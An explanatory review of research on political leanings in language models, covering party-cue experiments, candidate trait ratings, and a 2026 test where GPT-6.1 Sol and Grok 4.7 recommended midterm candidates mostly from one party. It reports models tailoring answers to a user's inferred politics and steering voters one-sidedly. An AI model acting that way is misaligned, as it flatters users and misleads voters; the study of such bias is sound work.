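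In *Framing the Narrative*, users' race, gender and age had small and inconsistent effects on the positions that models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, took on political questions, while users' stated ideology had a large effect. This result doesn't rule out that the models still guessed people's politics from their race, because the profiles combined race with a stated ideology, which would have made such a guess unnecessary. A model can also guess a user's politics without changing its own answer.

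There is some evidence that models treat users who reveal nothing about themselves as liberal. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models which answer the person posing a partisan survey question would want to hear. With no information about the person, the models chose the answer more typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one more typical of Republicans 11% of the time. However, when the models were asked who was likely to be posing the question, 94% of their answers described a researcher, pollster or academic. The result may therefore reflect how the models classify academics rather than people in general.

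Three reports concern LGBTQ candidates. In *Algorithmic Electability* (2026), six models each evaluated 18 candidate profiles five times, for a total of 540 evaluations. The profiles had the same qualifications but different sexual orientations, gender identities and leadership styles. The evaluations covered qualities such as competence and electability, and none asked for the candidate's party. The published abstract gives no results, but *Algorithmic Electability and Democratic Representation* (2027), an abstract for a January conference, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that the models often rated candidates who departed from conventional expectations of a leader as equally qualified but less likely to win, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. *Artificial Judgment* (2026) reports a similar pattern across four policy areas, with a consistent penalty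 for LGBTQ candidates in electability, a smaller penalty in competence and no significant difference in leadership.

A low electability rating is a prediction about voters, so it isn't good evidence of the model's own preferences. The prediction may be right. Northwestern University's *Many more US voters support gay candidates* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Naunov asked nearly 2,600 people to evaluate invented candidates for Congress. According to Axios' *Gender stereotypes still influence voter preferences* (2026), both Democrats and Republicans penalised candidates who didn't conform to gender stereotypes. Democrats preferred gay candidates, but only those with a conventionally masculine manner.

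Naunov's participants judged candidates from their own party, so they had no need to guess a candidate's party from his sexuality. A model given a profile that lists no party may treat an LGBTQ candidate as a Democrat, as most are. Its electability rating could then depend partly on how it rates Democrats' chances.

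## What changes when the party is named

A skew in party labels reveals a preference only if the model treats one party as better than the other. Researchers can look for this by telling the model the party instead of asking it to guess. They add a party name, known as a party cue, to a text and see whether the model judges the text differently. They also show the model the same text without a cue, as a control. The wording is otherwise identical, so any consistent difference must come from the name.

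The meaning of the difference depends on what the model has to judge. The author's party is useful evidence when the model judges whether a vague sentence about borders favours immigration. But party is irrelevant to whether the sentence is well written, so higher marks for one party on writing quality look much more like favouritism.

### Austrian statements with party names added

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment that the political scientists Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had run with ten human coders. The experiment used 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer removed all party names, then changed "We" to "We Greens", for example, or named the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the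 far-right Freedom Party. The coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

Each person saw one randomly chosen version of each statement. The four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B) rated all five versions in separate conversations. Each model did this ten times at a temperature of zero, and its most common answer for each version counted as its rating.

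The Green label raised the chance of a "positive" rating by about 46 percentage points in the models and 22 in the human coders. But Vallejo Vera and Driggers also give a more cautious estimate for the models, of only 14 points. Both estimates for the models come from the same kind of formula:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(k − b)).

Here k is how hard it is for a statement to count as positive, and b is the effect of the party label, which is zero when a statement has no label. For the Greens, the cautious estimate, which ignores differences between statements, has k = 0.33 and b = 0.56, so the label raises the chance that a statement counts as positive from 42% to 56%. The larger estimate, which allows for each statement's content, has k = 1.78 and b = 2.19, so the label raises the chance from 14% to 60%.

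The larger figure is for a typical statement, which the models would usually call neutral without a label. The smaller one averages over all 200 statements, including many whose wording is so clear that a label hardly matters. On average, the Freedom Party label lowered "positive" ratings by 16 points and raised "negative" ones by 17, but for the typical statement, the published coefficients imply that it raised "negative" ratings from 8% to 59%.

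The models, run at a temperature of zero, answer more consistently than the human coders, which may explain part of the gap between 46 and 22. A label that shifted everyone's judgement by the same amount would change consistent raters' answers more reliably. But the models also reacted to the Social Democrats' name, which had no effect on the human coders.

A party label helps to interpret a vague sentence, because "positive" meant favourable to immigration and the Greens favour it more than the Freedom Party does. The results therefore don't show that the models liked the Greens. Models may rely on the label too much because they overestimate how far apart parties are, as *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* found for Democrats and Republicans. Telling the models to ignore the party names did not remove the effect, which is a serious problem for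 researchers who want ratings of the text alone, whatever its cause.

### Looking for an American equivalent

No published study appears to have tested the same policy statements under Democratic and Republican labels in this way. The closest American work, Rozado's *Danger in the Machine* (2023), used insults to test OpenAI's moderation system, a separate program that flags harmful text. The system was more likely to classify negative comments as hateful when they were about Democrats than when the same comments were about Republicans. This is better evidence of unequal treatment than the Austrian result, because the party's name doesn't help to interpret the insult.

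The result is also old and covers only one system. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, an article from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes a later study in which Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems on 1.3 million sentences. The systems often disagreed about whether a sentence was hateful, and OpenAI's moderation system was among the less consistent. The article gives no figures by party.

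*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) shows what partisan judgement looks like when researchers create it on purpose. They gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and asked them to identify hate speech. One of the two larger models flagged these shares of the texts:

| Persona | Texts aimed at Democrats | Texts aimed at Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| Right-wing | 49.0% | 68.0% |

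The left-wing and right-wing personas were each more sensitive than the other to attacks on their own side, except in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Its left-wing personas flagged a larger share of texts than its right-wing personas did, both about Democrats (54.8% against 41.5%) and about Republicans (51.2% against 40.6%), so they were stricter overall. A researcher looking only at attacks on Democrats would have mistaken this strictness for partisanship.

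A politician's name can also act as a party cue. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians from many countries into the same 450 news sentences. Seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative about the politician. Each model received 593,550 prompts in each of six languages.

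The researchers measured inconsistency with entropy, which is zero when every name in a sentence gets the same rating and grows as the ratings spread out. Entropy doesn't measure which names get better ratings, so they also compared average ratings across the political spectrum. Politicians of the left and centre got more positive ratings than those of the right and far right, and the gap was generally bigger in larger models.

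Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced the politicians with fictional people of the same sex, age and country, and most of the gap disappeared. Most of it must therefore have come from what the models had learned about the politicians, rather than from demographic stereotypes. The models may have learned that news about far-right politicians is usually critical, and used this to interpret unclear sentences. This might help with real news, but it could only mislead them here, because the researchers had put every name into every sentence. The result may not carry over to Republicans, because the sentences came from European news outlets and the politicians from many party systems.

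Newer models still respond to the name on a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), models rated identical documents labeled with the names of different AI developers and people, not parties. Claude's ratings averaged 0.279 higher when the label named a rival developer, but for one text, about chess, they were 0.77 higher. A study of American party labels would therefore need many statements, because the effect on one text can be nearly three times the average.

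A test that names a party would have to make clear whose party it is. Törnberg and Schimmel presented the user as a Republican by starting questions from a political quiz with "As a conservative Republican". GPT-5's average answer moved from −1.07, left of centre, to +0.47, right of centre. Four of the other five models also crossed the midpoint, while presenting the user as a progressive Democrat changed little. A tweet that begins "As a Republican, I" could have a similar effect if the model takes it for the user's own words. The test would then measure how the model adapts to its user, not how it judges Republicans.

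### Traits of Biden, Harris and Trump

Another approach is to ask models directly which politician has a good or bad quality. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They asked 573 basic questions in 22 versions each, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". Twenty-seven of the basic questions asked which candidate was most "trustworthy", "divisive" and so on.

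The answers were free text, so GPT-4o mini converted each one into five scores between 0 and 1, for Trump, Harris, Biden, "Other" and "Unsure". Cen and colleagues dropped the last two and rescaled the rest to add up to 100. An answer that scored 0.2 for Trump, 0.1 each for Harris and Biden, and 0.6 for "Unsure" would therefore give Trump 50 points and the two Democrats 25 each, even though "Unsure" had the highest score.

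That matters because the models often declined to answer. "Other" and "Unsure" together accounted for more than 40% of the score on every trait. Rescaling also gives a model that nearly always declines the same weight as one that nearly always answers.

Trump scored high on "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", but also on "charismatic". Harris scored high on "compassionate" and "honorable", and Biden scored higher than both on "diplomatic" and "principled". Harris and Trump were about equal on "competent", "ethical", "qualified" and "trustworthy". A model that rated Democrats higher on every positive trait would not have produced those ties. Adding up the scores by party would hide them, because two of the three politicians were Democrats and would together get two-thirds of the points even if all three tied.

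Biden left the race on 21 July, two days before the daily questions began, so the study has no scores from before his withdrawal. Cen and colleagues instead compared the period up to 5 August, when Harris became the nominee, with the months after it. Biden's share fell on every trait except "incompetent". Because the scores always add up to 100, the other two had to gain whatever he lost:

| Who gained most of Biden's lost share | Traits |
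|---|---|
| Harris | authoritative, charismatic, compassionate, diplomatic, likable, popular, pragmatic, strategic, weak |
| Trump | competent, decisive, qualified, tenacious, trustworthy |
| Both about equally | effective, fragile |

Harris gained only some of these traits, but she should have gained nearly all of them if the models had attached them to the Democratic party. Trump gained most on competence and trustworthiness, while Harris gained "weak" along with several positive traits. Her score for "honest" rose considerably, but her scores for "ethical" and "qualified" fell.

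The nomination may not have caused these changes. Most of the models had no access to the internet and could not have read about it. Developers also updated some models during the study, including GPT-4o in early October. Cen and colleagues say their comparison is not a causal analysis. The traits also do not separate a model's opinion from its knowledge. A model may call Trump divisive because he divides the public, and many of his supporters would agree that he does.

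### Trust and the word "republican"

Direct questions about politicians can lead models to refuse or answer cautiously. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) avoids this problem by using word associations instead. A model is given a word and responds with three related words. Existing datasets contained such responses from people and three models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku) for about 12,000 words, each repeated 100 times.

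Abramski and colleagues linked each word to its answers to make a network, with stronger links for more frequent answers. They then placed a quantity called activation on the word "democrat". At each step a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours, with more going along the stronger links. After a fixed number of steps, the researchers recorded how much had reached each of nearly 1,000 words that people associate with trust. They did the same from "republican" and calculated, for each word t,

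difference(t) = activation from "democrat" − activation from "republican".

The procedure covered eight emotions. Positive differences mean a closer link to Democrats. Trust was more closely linked to Democrats in the human network, but to Republicans in all three models.

The models differed on the other emotions. Llama 3 linked anger, disgust, fear and sadness more to Democrats, while Mistral and the human network linked them more to Republicans. Haiku was close to neutral on anger, disgust and sadness but linked fear more to Republicans. By this measure, then, the models did not share a lean towards the Democrats.

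However, the measure is fragile. Well-connected words collect activation from across the network, so the researchers had to rescale the results, and the two usual methods disagreed. One method linked all eight emotions, including both joy and sadness, to a single party within each network. Abramski and colleagues chose the other because it better matched a psychological theory in which opposite emotions go to opposite parties. The choice is understandable, but it means that the findings depend partly on the theory. The word "republican" is also ambiguous, because some of the human participants were British, and in Britain it can mean an opponent of the monarchy.

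### Praised and disgraced candidates

The most direct test is to apply the earlier comparison of flattering and unflattering texts to an unnamed candidate. In one version, for example, a candidate for the state legislature finds $5,000 in a car park and hands it to the police, and in another the candidate keeps it. A third version, in which the candidate only speaks to reporters, would show what the model answers when there is nothing to praise or blame.

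No published study appears to have run this test. The nearest is an experiment that names the parties, by Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Western Politics*. They gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus, two sentences that differed only in the party or leader and asked which was "more logically plausible". They varied the order of the names and asked three times. The models chose between the parties as follows:

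| Description | Democrats chosen | Republicans chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 48 |
| Bad | 43 | 580 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that models associate Democrats with good and Republicans with bad. The answers reversed almost completely for the bad descriptions, whereas a model with a habit of answering "Democrat" would have chosen the Democrats for those too. The results for presidents were similar, with 93.0% of associations positive for Biden, Obama and Kennedy, against 6.2% for Trump, Nixon and Bush.

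The size of the gap is less informative than its direction. The models could refuse but seldom did, so this was close to a forced choice, which can exaggerate a slight difference. The counts also come from only 40 descriptions of parties, repeated across models and runs. Kumar and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI report "bias rates" of over 91% for every model, but they count a model as biased about a pair if it picks a side in all three runs. A model that chose each party half the time could have a bias rate of 100%.

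Some descriptions also fit one party for reasons that have little to do with merit. "Support of marginalized communities" is close to how Democrats describe their own programme, and Trump has in fact faced "multiple legal indictments". Other descriptions, such as the embezzlement of disaster relief funds, have no link to either party's platform. Separate counts for the two kinds of description would be more informative, but the paper gives only totals.

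Hiding the party, as in the car park example, would bring the test closer to ordinary party labelling. It would also bring in the model's prior. In terms of odds, a consistent model should reason that

odds of Democrat after the story = odds before × (how common the conduct is among Democrats / how common it is among Republicans).

A model might give an unnamed candidate a 60% chance of being a Democrat, which is odds of 1.5. If it rates Republicans as twice as likely as Democrats to keep the money, then adding that the candidate kept it lowers the odds to 0.75 and the chance to 43%. The model's answer would change from "Democrat" to "Republican" if it had to choose one. With a starting chance of 80%, the same ratio would lower the figure only to 67%, and the answer would still be "Democrat". Forced labels could therefore hide the effect or exaggerate it.

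Helping refugees or supporting gun owners would reveal the party, so the stories should involve honesty, courage or kindness in settings with no political meaning. With about 200 unrelated stories in each version, the difference between two shares would have a standard error of around 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a gap of 10 points or more. The wording should also vary, with the party names in both orders and "can't tell" as an option in some versions.

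If the model labeled praised and disgraced candidates "Democrat" equally often, any overall skew would have to come from something other than an association between party and merit. If it consistently labeled the praised candidates Democrats and the disgraced ones Republicans, it would be associating party with merit, though perhaps only because it estimated a higher rate of misconduct among Republicans. To test this explanation, researchers could state in the prompt that official records show equal rates of misconduct in the two parties. Any remaining gap would be harder to attribute to estimated misconduct rates, although models don't always use such information properly.

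A researcher can also name the candidate's party, keep the theft of the $5,000 the same, and ask the model to rate the seriousness of the offence from 1 to 10. How often each party's politicians steal does not affect how serious this theft was, so a harsher average rating for Republicans than for Democrats, across many offences and wordings, would be considerably better evidence of a preference than any count of party labels.

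## Asking the model to choose a candidate

Some researchers ask a model whom it would vote for, or whom the user should vote for. Labeling a candidate requires only a fact about that person, but choosing between two candidates also requires a standard for what makes one better. Most prompts don't supply that standard, so it has to come from the model's training, its instructions or what it reads before it answers. Because no choice is factually right or wrong, researchers can't calculate a label skew. Instead, they count how often the model chooses one party's candidates across many races or repetitions.

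### Biden against Trump in 2024

Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 tuned models to vote in that year's presidential election, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee. The prompt allowed only "Donald Trump" or "Joe Biden", and each model voted 100 times, with the order of the names reversed in half of the runs. GPT-4 Turbo, Solar and the Claude models refused more than half the time. The researchers then set the election in "a virtual world" for these models, and all of them voted.

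Sixteen of the 18 models chose Biden every time. Gemini Pro 1.0 gave him 74 votes, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, gave him 84.

As with repeated party labels, a hundred identical votes don't mean that a model had no chance of choosing Trump. The closed models ran at a temperature of 1, where a model with a 97% chance of answering "Biden" would vote for him 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. The open-weight models ran at 0.7, which would raise a 92% chance at temperature 1 to about 97%.

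A model's vote for Biden over Trump could also reflect a bias against Trump in particular rather than a preference for Democrats. Potter and colleagues therefore ran three more contests with ten models: Kamala Harris against Trump, an unnamed Democrat against an unnamed Republican, and Labour against the Conservatives in Britain. The models again leaned strongly to the left overall. Of these contests, the one between unnamed Americans best measures a preference between parties, because the model is told only each candidate's party.

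The researchers also had three base models vote, and compared them with their tuned versions:

| Model | Votes for Biden, base | Votes for Biden, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47 | 100 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 100 | 100 |

The base Llama chose Trump 15 times, all when his name was first. That was 30% of the runs with that order, so the order of the names explains part of its result.

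Tuning can make a model's answers more uniform, which might turn 85 votes into 100 without any change in its leaning. That can't explain Mixtral's shift toward Biden, because exaggerating its original split of 47 to 53 would have given Trump more votes. When the models described the two men's policies, an automatic sentiment score also favored Biden, by 0.127 in the base models and 0.184 in the tuned ones. For questions about the policies' negative effects, the gap was 0.012 in the base models and 0.117 in the tuned ones. So tuning seems to have increased the Democratic leaning of at least some models in 2024, although Potter and colleagues could not tell which part of the training was responsible.

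### Recommendations for the 2026 midterms

In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran a similar test on hundreds of real races. It asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 who to vote for in each race, using their APIs with web search on. The prompt ended: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." The prompt named the race but not the candidates, so the models had to find out who was running.

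The main sample had 479 races for Congress and for governor. Convovo asked about each one three times, which makes 1,437 answers per model, and kept 27 races with unusual line-ups separate. Its software looked for a refusal or a candidate's name at the start of each answer, and people checked the unclear cases. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked out the totals from Convovo's public data:

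| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Independent or other | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When GPT chose a major-party candidate, it named the Democrat 97% of the time, while Grok named the Republican 92% of the time. These percentages leave out refusals and answers that named other candidates. As a share of all 1,437 answers, GPT named the Democrat in 75% and Grok named the Republican in 66%.

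The refusals can't explain the imbalance. If every refusal by GPT were counted as a choice of the Republican, GPT would still have chosen the Democrat in 76% of its choices between the parties. If every refusal by Grok were counted as a choice of the Democrat, Grok would still have chosen the Republican in 67%.

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the study, adds that the two models agreed in less than 10% of cases. It also reports that GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

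These districts help to rule out the explanation that a model picked Democrats for their experience or their chance of winning. In a heavily Republican district, the Republican is nearly always the likely winner and often already holds the seat, so a model using either criterion would seldom have picked the Democrat. Grok's choices were not as rigid as they look from its total, since Parikh found it was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

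### The API and the app

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation. A spokesperson said "the API doesn't reflect the experience people have" with ChatGPT. Convovo itself had reported that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are trained to avoid political questions that could expose biases.

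Preliminary results from a study of real accounts largely support OpenAI on this point. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms. Some of the questions asked for advice, for example whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most. Two other AI models judged the answers and found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576. In both, ChatGPT could draw on its memory of the user's earlier conversations.

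Through the API, GPT-6.1 Sol named a candidate in 78% of its answers. The app doesn't fully explain the difference, because the people in the audit also stated a priority and didn't forbid hedging. Some chatbots do recommend candidates in ordinary use, as McQue (2026) reported just before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

OpenAI's reply is a good reason not to apply the 97% to ChatGPT. It is a weaker answer to whether the model has a political leaning, because an app's refusal to choose hides any choice the model would otherwise make. Other companies also use the API to build products that don't include ChatGPT's instructions.

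### Training, instructions or search results

The two models used very different sources when choosing a candidate. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23% and the social network X in 41%. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. OpenAI has content deals with the last three, which may help explain why GPT used them so heavily.

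But a model's sources depend partly on the model itself, because it writes its own searches. GPT was more likely to search for candidates' positions on health care and abortion, and Grok for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT also looked up Democrats more often and sometimes didn't look up their Republican opponents at all, while Grok was more likely to look up both. Parikh suspects that the models were searching for reasons to support a lean they already had. If he is right, the one-sided sources may have contributed to the lean, but they also partly resulted from it.

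Convovo then switched search off. In a first trial with 30 races, GPT received the candidates' names and picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, declining to choose in the other five races. Grok picked three Democrats and declined 27 times. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean is "in the weights", the numbers a model acquires in training, and that Grok's comes from its "search pattern".

Without search results, GPT chose Democrats 24 times out of 25, about the same share as in the main test. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT doesn't need search results to make one-sided choices, at least when the prompt names the candidates.

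The evidence about Grok is weaker. Convovo repeated the test on all 479 races without search and with the candidates' names and parties added to the prompt. Grok refused all three times in 441 races, compared with 43 for GPT. But listing rival candidates could itself cause refusals, by making the prompt look more like a request for a political endorsement. Convovo also asked the original question without search, which better isolates the effect of search, but it gives figures only for the version with names.

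A refusal doesn't show that a model is neutral. If Grok had answered in those 441 races, it might have picked mostly Republicans or mostly Democrats, and the three choices it made in the first trial are far too few to tell. The test does show that Grok's willingness to choose depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the question.

Hidden instructions are another possibility. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that Convovo had not written and could not read or remove. These tokens may contain guidance on political questions, or only descriptions of the search tools. Until the developer publishes them, tests through the API can only measure Grok together with this unknown text.

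Swapping the pages each model found would separate these explanations better. Convovo could save the pages, turn search off, and give GPT's pages to Grok and Grok's to GPT. If Grok then chose mostly Democrats and GPT mostly Republicans, the pages would be the main cause. If each model kept to its usual party, the cause would have to be training or hidden instructions. The prompts should name the candidates in both conditions, so that only the pages differ.

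For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models an open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the election. Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet, so it doesn't rely mainly on conservative sources for every question. GPT took about a quarter of its citations from government websites and almost a fifth from candidates' own sites. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources for the same question on the same day.

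This could fit with Convovo's findings if Grok looks for voting recommendations when it has to give a single name, since newspapers publish them less often than campaign groups do. Voter guides also aren't news outlets, so Grok could cite the *Times* more than any other newspaper and still cite conservative guides often.

Small voter-guide websites caused some of the errors in chatbots' voter guides, and they could also sway which candidates chatbots recommend. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited one such site, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

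### Earlier versions of Grok

A year before Convovo's test, Grok appeared to choose the other party. PJ Media (2025), a conservative site, reported in November that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket for a sample ballot from Virginia. When its writer gave Grok part of a California ballot, Grok also advised voting for Governor Gavin Newsom's redistricting measure. The report relied partly on screenshots, which may leave out what the user typed earlier, so it can't be used to estimate how often Grok chooses each party.

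Grok's developer, xAI, had changed the model's instructions by then. In July 2025, it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). A *New York Times* analysis, summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, found that such changes moved Grok's answers to the right. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, which the *Times* took as a sign that instructions have only a limited effect.

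In a poll by the AI company Opper, *Which party has your vote?*, Grok 4.1 Fast chose the Republican Party, while GPT-5.4 and three other models chose the Democratic Party. Each model answered only once, so the result is little more than an anecdote.

These reports used different Grok versions, questions and instructions, so they don't show when or why its choices changed. But they make it risky to call Grok Republican or Democratic without giving a version and a date. A developer can change a model's choices by editing a paragraph of instructions, which is much quicker than training a new model.

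### Party recommendations in Japan

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) is the most detailed study of how search and a voter's opinions affect recommendations. In the week before Japan's election of 8 February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall sent questions from invented voters to GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two set-ups of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched X.

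Each prompt listed 11 parties, gave the voter's sex, region and type of area, and told the model to search for current information and name one party. In 24 of the 25 versions, the voter also stated an opinion on one of 12 issues. The other version gave no opinion, so it is the closest to Convovo's question.

Given no opinion, Grok recommended the governing conservative party, the Liberal Democrats, in 50% of its answers with web search alone and in 41% with both web and X search. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended that party in only about 5% of their answers. Miyazaki and Hall attribute these low shares to refusals, since GPT-5 Mini refused 55% of the time and Gemini 66%.

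Answers that named no party explain only part of the difference. If we count only the answers that named a party, the Liberal Democrats' share rises to about 10% for GPT-5 Mini and 14% for Gemini, still far below Grok's. GPT-5 Mini named the Communist Party more often than the Liberal Democrats. But GPT-4o Mini, an older model from the same developer, recommended the Liberal Democrats 48% of the time, so the models showed no general preference for the left.

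The models' recommendations depended heavily on whether the voter supported amending the constitution. Support raised the Liberal Democrats' share by 50 to 68 percentage points, depending on the model, and opposition raised the Communists' share by 37 to 98 points. The voter's sex changed the shares by 7 points at most.

The Communists gained most from left-wing opinions even though two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held similar positions. Miyazaki and Hall think this is because the Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while major newspapers block them. GPT-5 Mini cited party websites more than any other type of source in 42% of its answers, and most of those citations were to the Communists' site.

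This is plausible, but the citations don't prove that the pages determined the recommendation. A model could have learned in training that the Communists are known for opposing changes to the constitution, then cited their website to support an answer it would have given anyway. The same problem applies to Convovo's search results.

The two versions of Grok are a more direct test because they used the same model with different sources. Adding X as a source changed each party's overall share by at most 2 points, and Reiwa, a left-wing party, gained the most. So access to X did not make Grok's recommendations more conservative in Japan, where candidates of every political view use X. The effect could differ in the United States.

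American voters' stated loyalties have a similarly strong influence. *LLMs as voting advice machines* gave models descriptions of voters who leaned towards one party. The models often refused to answer, but never recommended a Republican to a voter aligned with the Democrats, or the reverse. GPT-5.2 recommended each party in 16.7% of its answers and refused in the rest. These figures show no lean in the model's choices, because each recommendation matched the party the voter already favoured.

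Convovo's question included no information about the voter, so a model may have guessed the voter's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models with no information about a user usually predicted that the user wanted the answer typical of Democrats. GPT might recommend Democrats because it assumes the user is a Democrat. Potter and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way, since they asked the models themselves to vote.

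### Correct labels and one-sided choices

Like the Democratic pollster described earlier, a model can label every candidate's party correctly and still always choose the same side. If it correctly labelled both candidates in 479 two-party races, its label skew would be zero, even if it recommended the Democrat in every one.

A simple formula separates the two tasks. Suppose that a model which knows both candidates' parties picks the Democrat with probability

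P(Democrat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + x))),

where b is a fixed advantage for Democrats and x is the advantage of this particular Democrat over this particular Republican, for example because of a scandal. If the candidates are otherwise equal, x is zero. GPT's 97% then corresponds to a b of about 3.6, and Grok's 92% for Republicans to a b of about −2.4. A Republican's scandal would have to add more than 2.4 to x before Grok became likelier to pick the Democrat. Perfect labels are compatible with any value of b, including zero.

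A model needs to label candidates well to choose consistently by party. If a model always picks the candidate it takes for the Democrat, but mixes up the two candidates in one race out of ten, it will pick the Democrat only 90% of the time. If GPT chose by party alone, it must have identified the Democrat correctly in at least 97% of the answers where it picked a Democrat or a Republican.

Conversely, a prior could skew a model's labels for unfamiliar politicians even if the model recommended candidates from both parties equally often when it could identify their party.

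The fixed advantage b may also come from something other than the party's name. A model that gives the most weight to access to health care, for example, could pick Democrats in nearly every race because of their policies, even if the prompt never mentioned a party. To separate party from policy, researchers could invent a Democrat with typically Republican positions and a Republican with typically Democratic ones, and ask the model to choose between them. If GPT picked the Republican, its choice would depend more on policy than on the party label, and if it picked the Democrat, the reverse would be true.

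## Whether other measures of leaning agree

Researchers can also judge which party the model itself resembles, based on what it writes or how it votes when it plays a legislator. A model belongs to no party, so these studies have no ground truth and need some other standard of comparison.

### Phrases from Congress

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, compared models' vocabulary with legislators'. He picked 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 with the opposite pattern, such as "southern border" and "tax increases". Twenty tuned models, all released before 2025, then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. So did some base models and two models given extra training to make them left-wing or right-wing.

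Rozado measured how far each model's use of the phrases was from each party's with a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when two sets of frequencies, P and Q, are identical, and it grows as they differ. With H for entropy, the measure of spread mentioned earlier, the formula is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)].

A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means it writes more like a Democrat. Suppose there were only two phrases, and "gun violence" made up 80% of the Democrats' uses, 20% of the Republicans' and 60% of the model's. The model's divergence would be 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, so its score would be −0.09.

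Every tuned model scored closer to the Democrats. The base models did too, but by much less. To check the measure, Rozado applied the phrase counts to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' bias by the company AllSides.

Zero may not be the neutral point on this scale, though. The right-wing model used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones, while the left-wing model used far more Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English. The prompts could also have raised the count of Democratic phrases. One topic was voting rights, and "voting rights" is one of those phrases, so a model asked about the topic is likely to use it whatever it recommends. These problems affect all the models, so they cast more doubt on the size of the Democratic lean than on the differences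 between models.

Rozado also had GPT-4o mini label the politics of the recommendations and the models' sentiment towards 290 public figures. He then gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each. The tuned models leaned left on all three measures. The base models leaned slightly left in their recommendations and sentiment, but scored near the centre on the quizzes.

### Votes in Congress and answers to surveys

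Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used legislators' votes instead of their words. They told 43 models to act as members of the House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills, then combined the answers with the votes of 1,327 real members since 2007. They placed models and members on the same scale using W-NOMINATE, which is related to the method used to scale human politicians, so a model that is too far to the left can be identified by its position relative to the members.

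The models spanned nearly the whole gap between the two parties. GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B, were among the most conservative, and small models such as Llama 3.2 1B were among the most liberal. The scale has a second dimension, which Aldahoul and colleagues connect with civil rights. They call the models liberal on this dimension. But they also put conservatives at its upper end and most of the models above the Republicans, so the result is hard to interpret.

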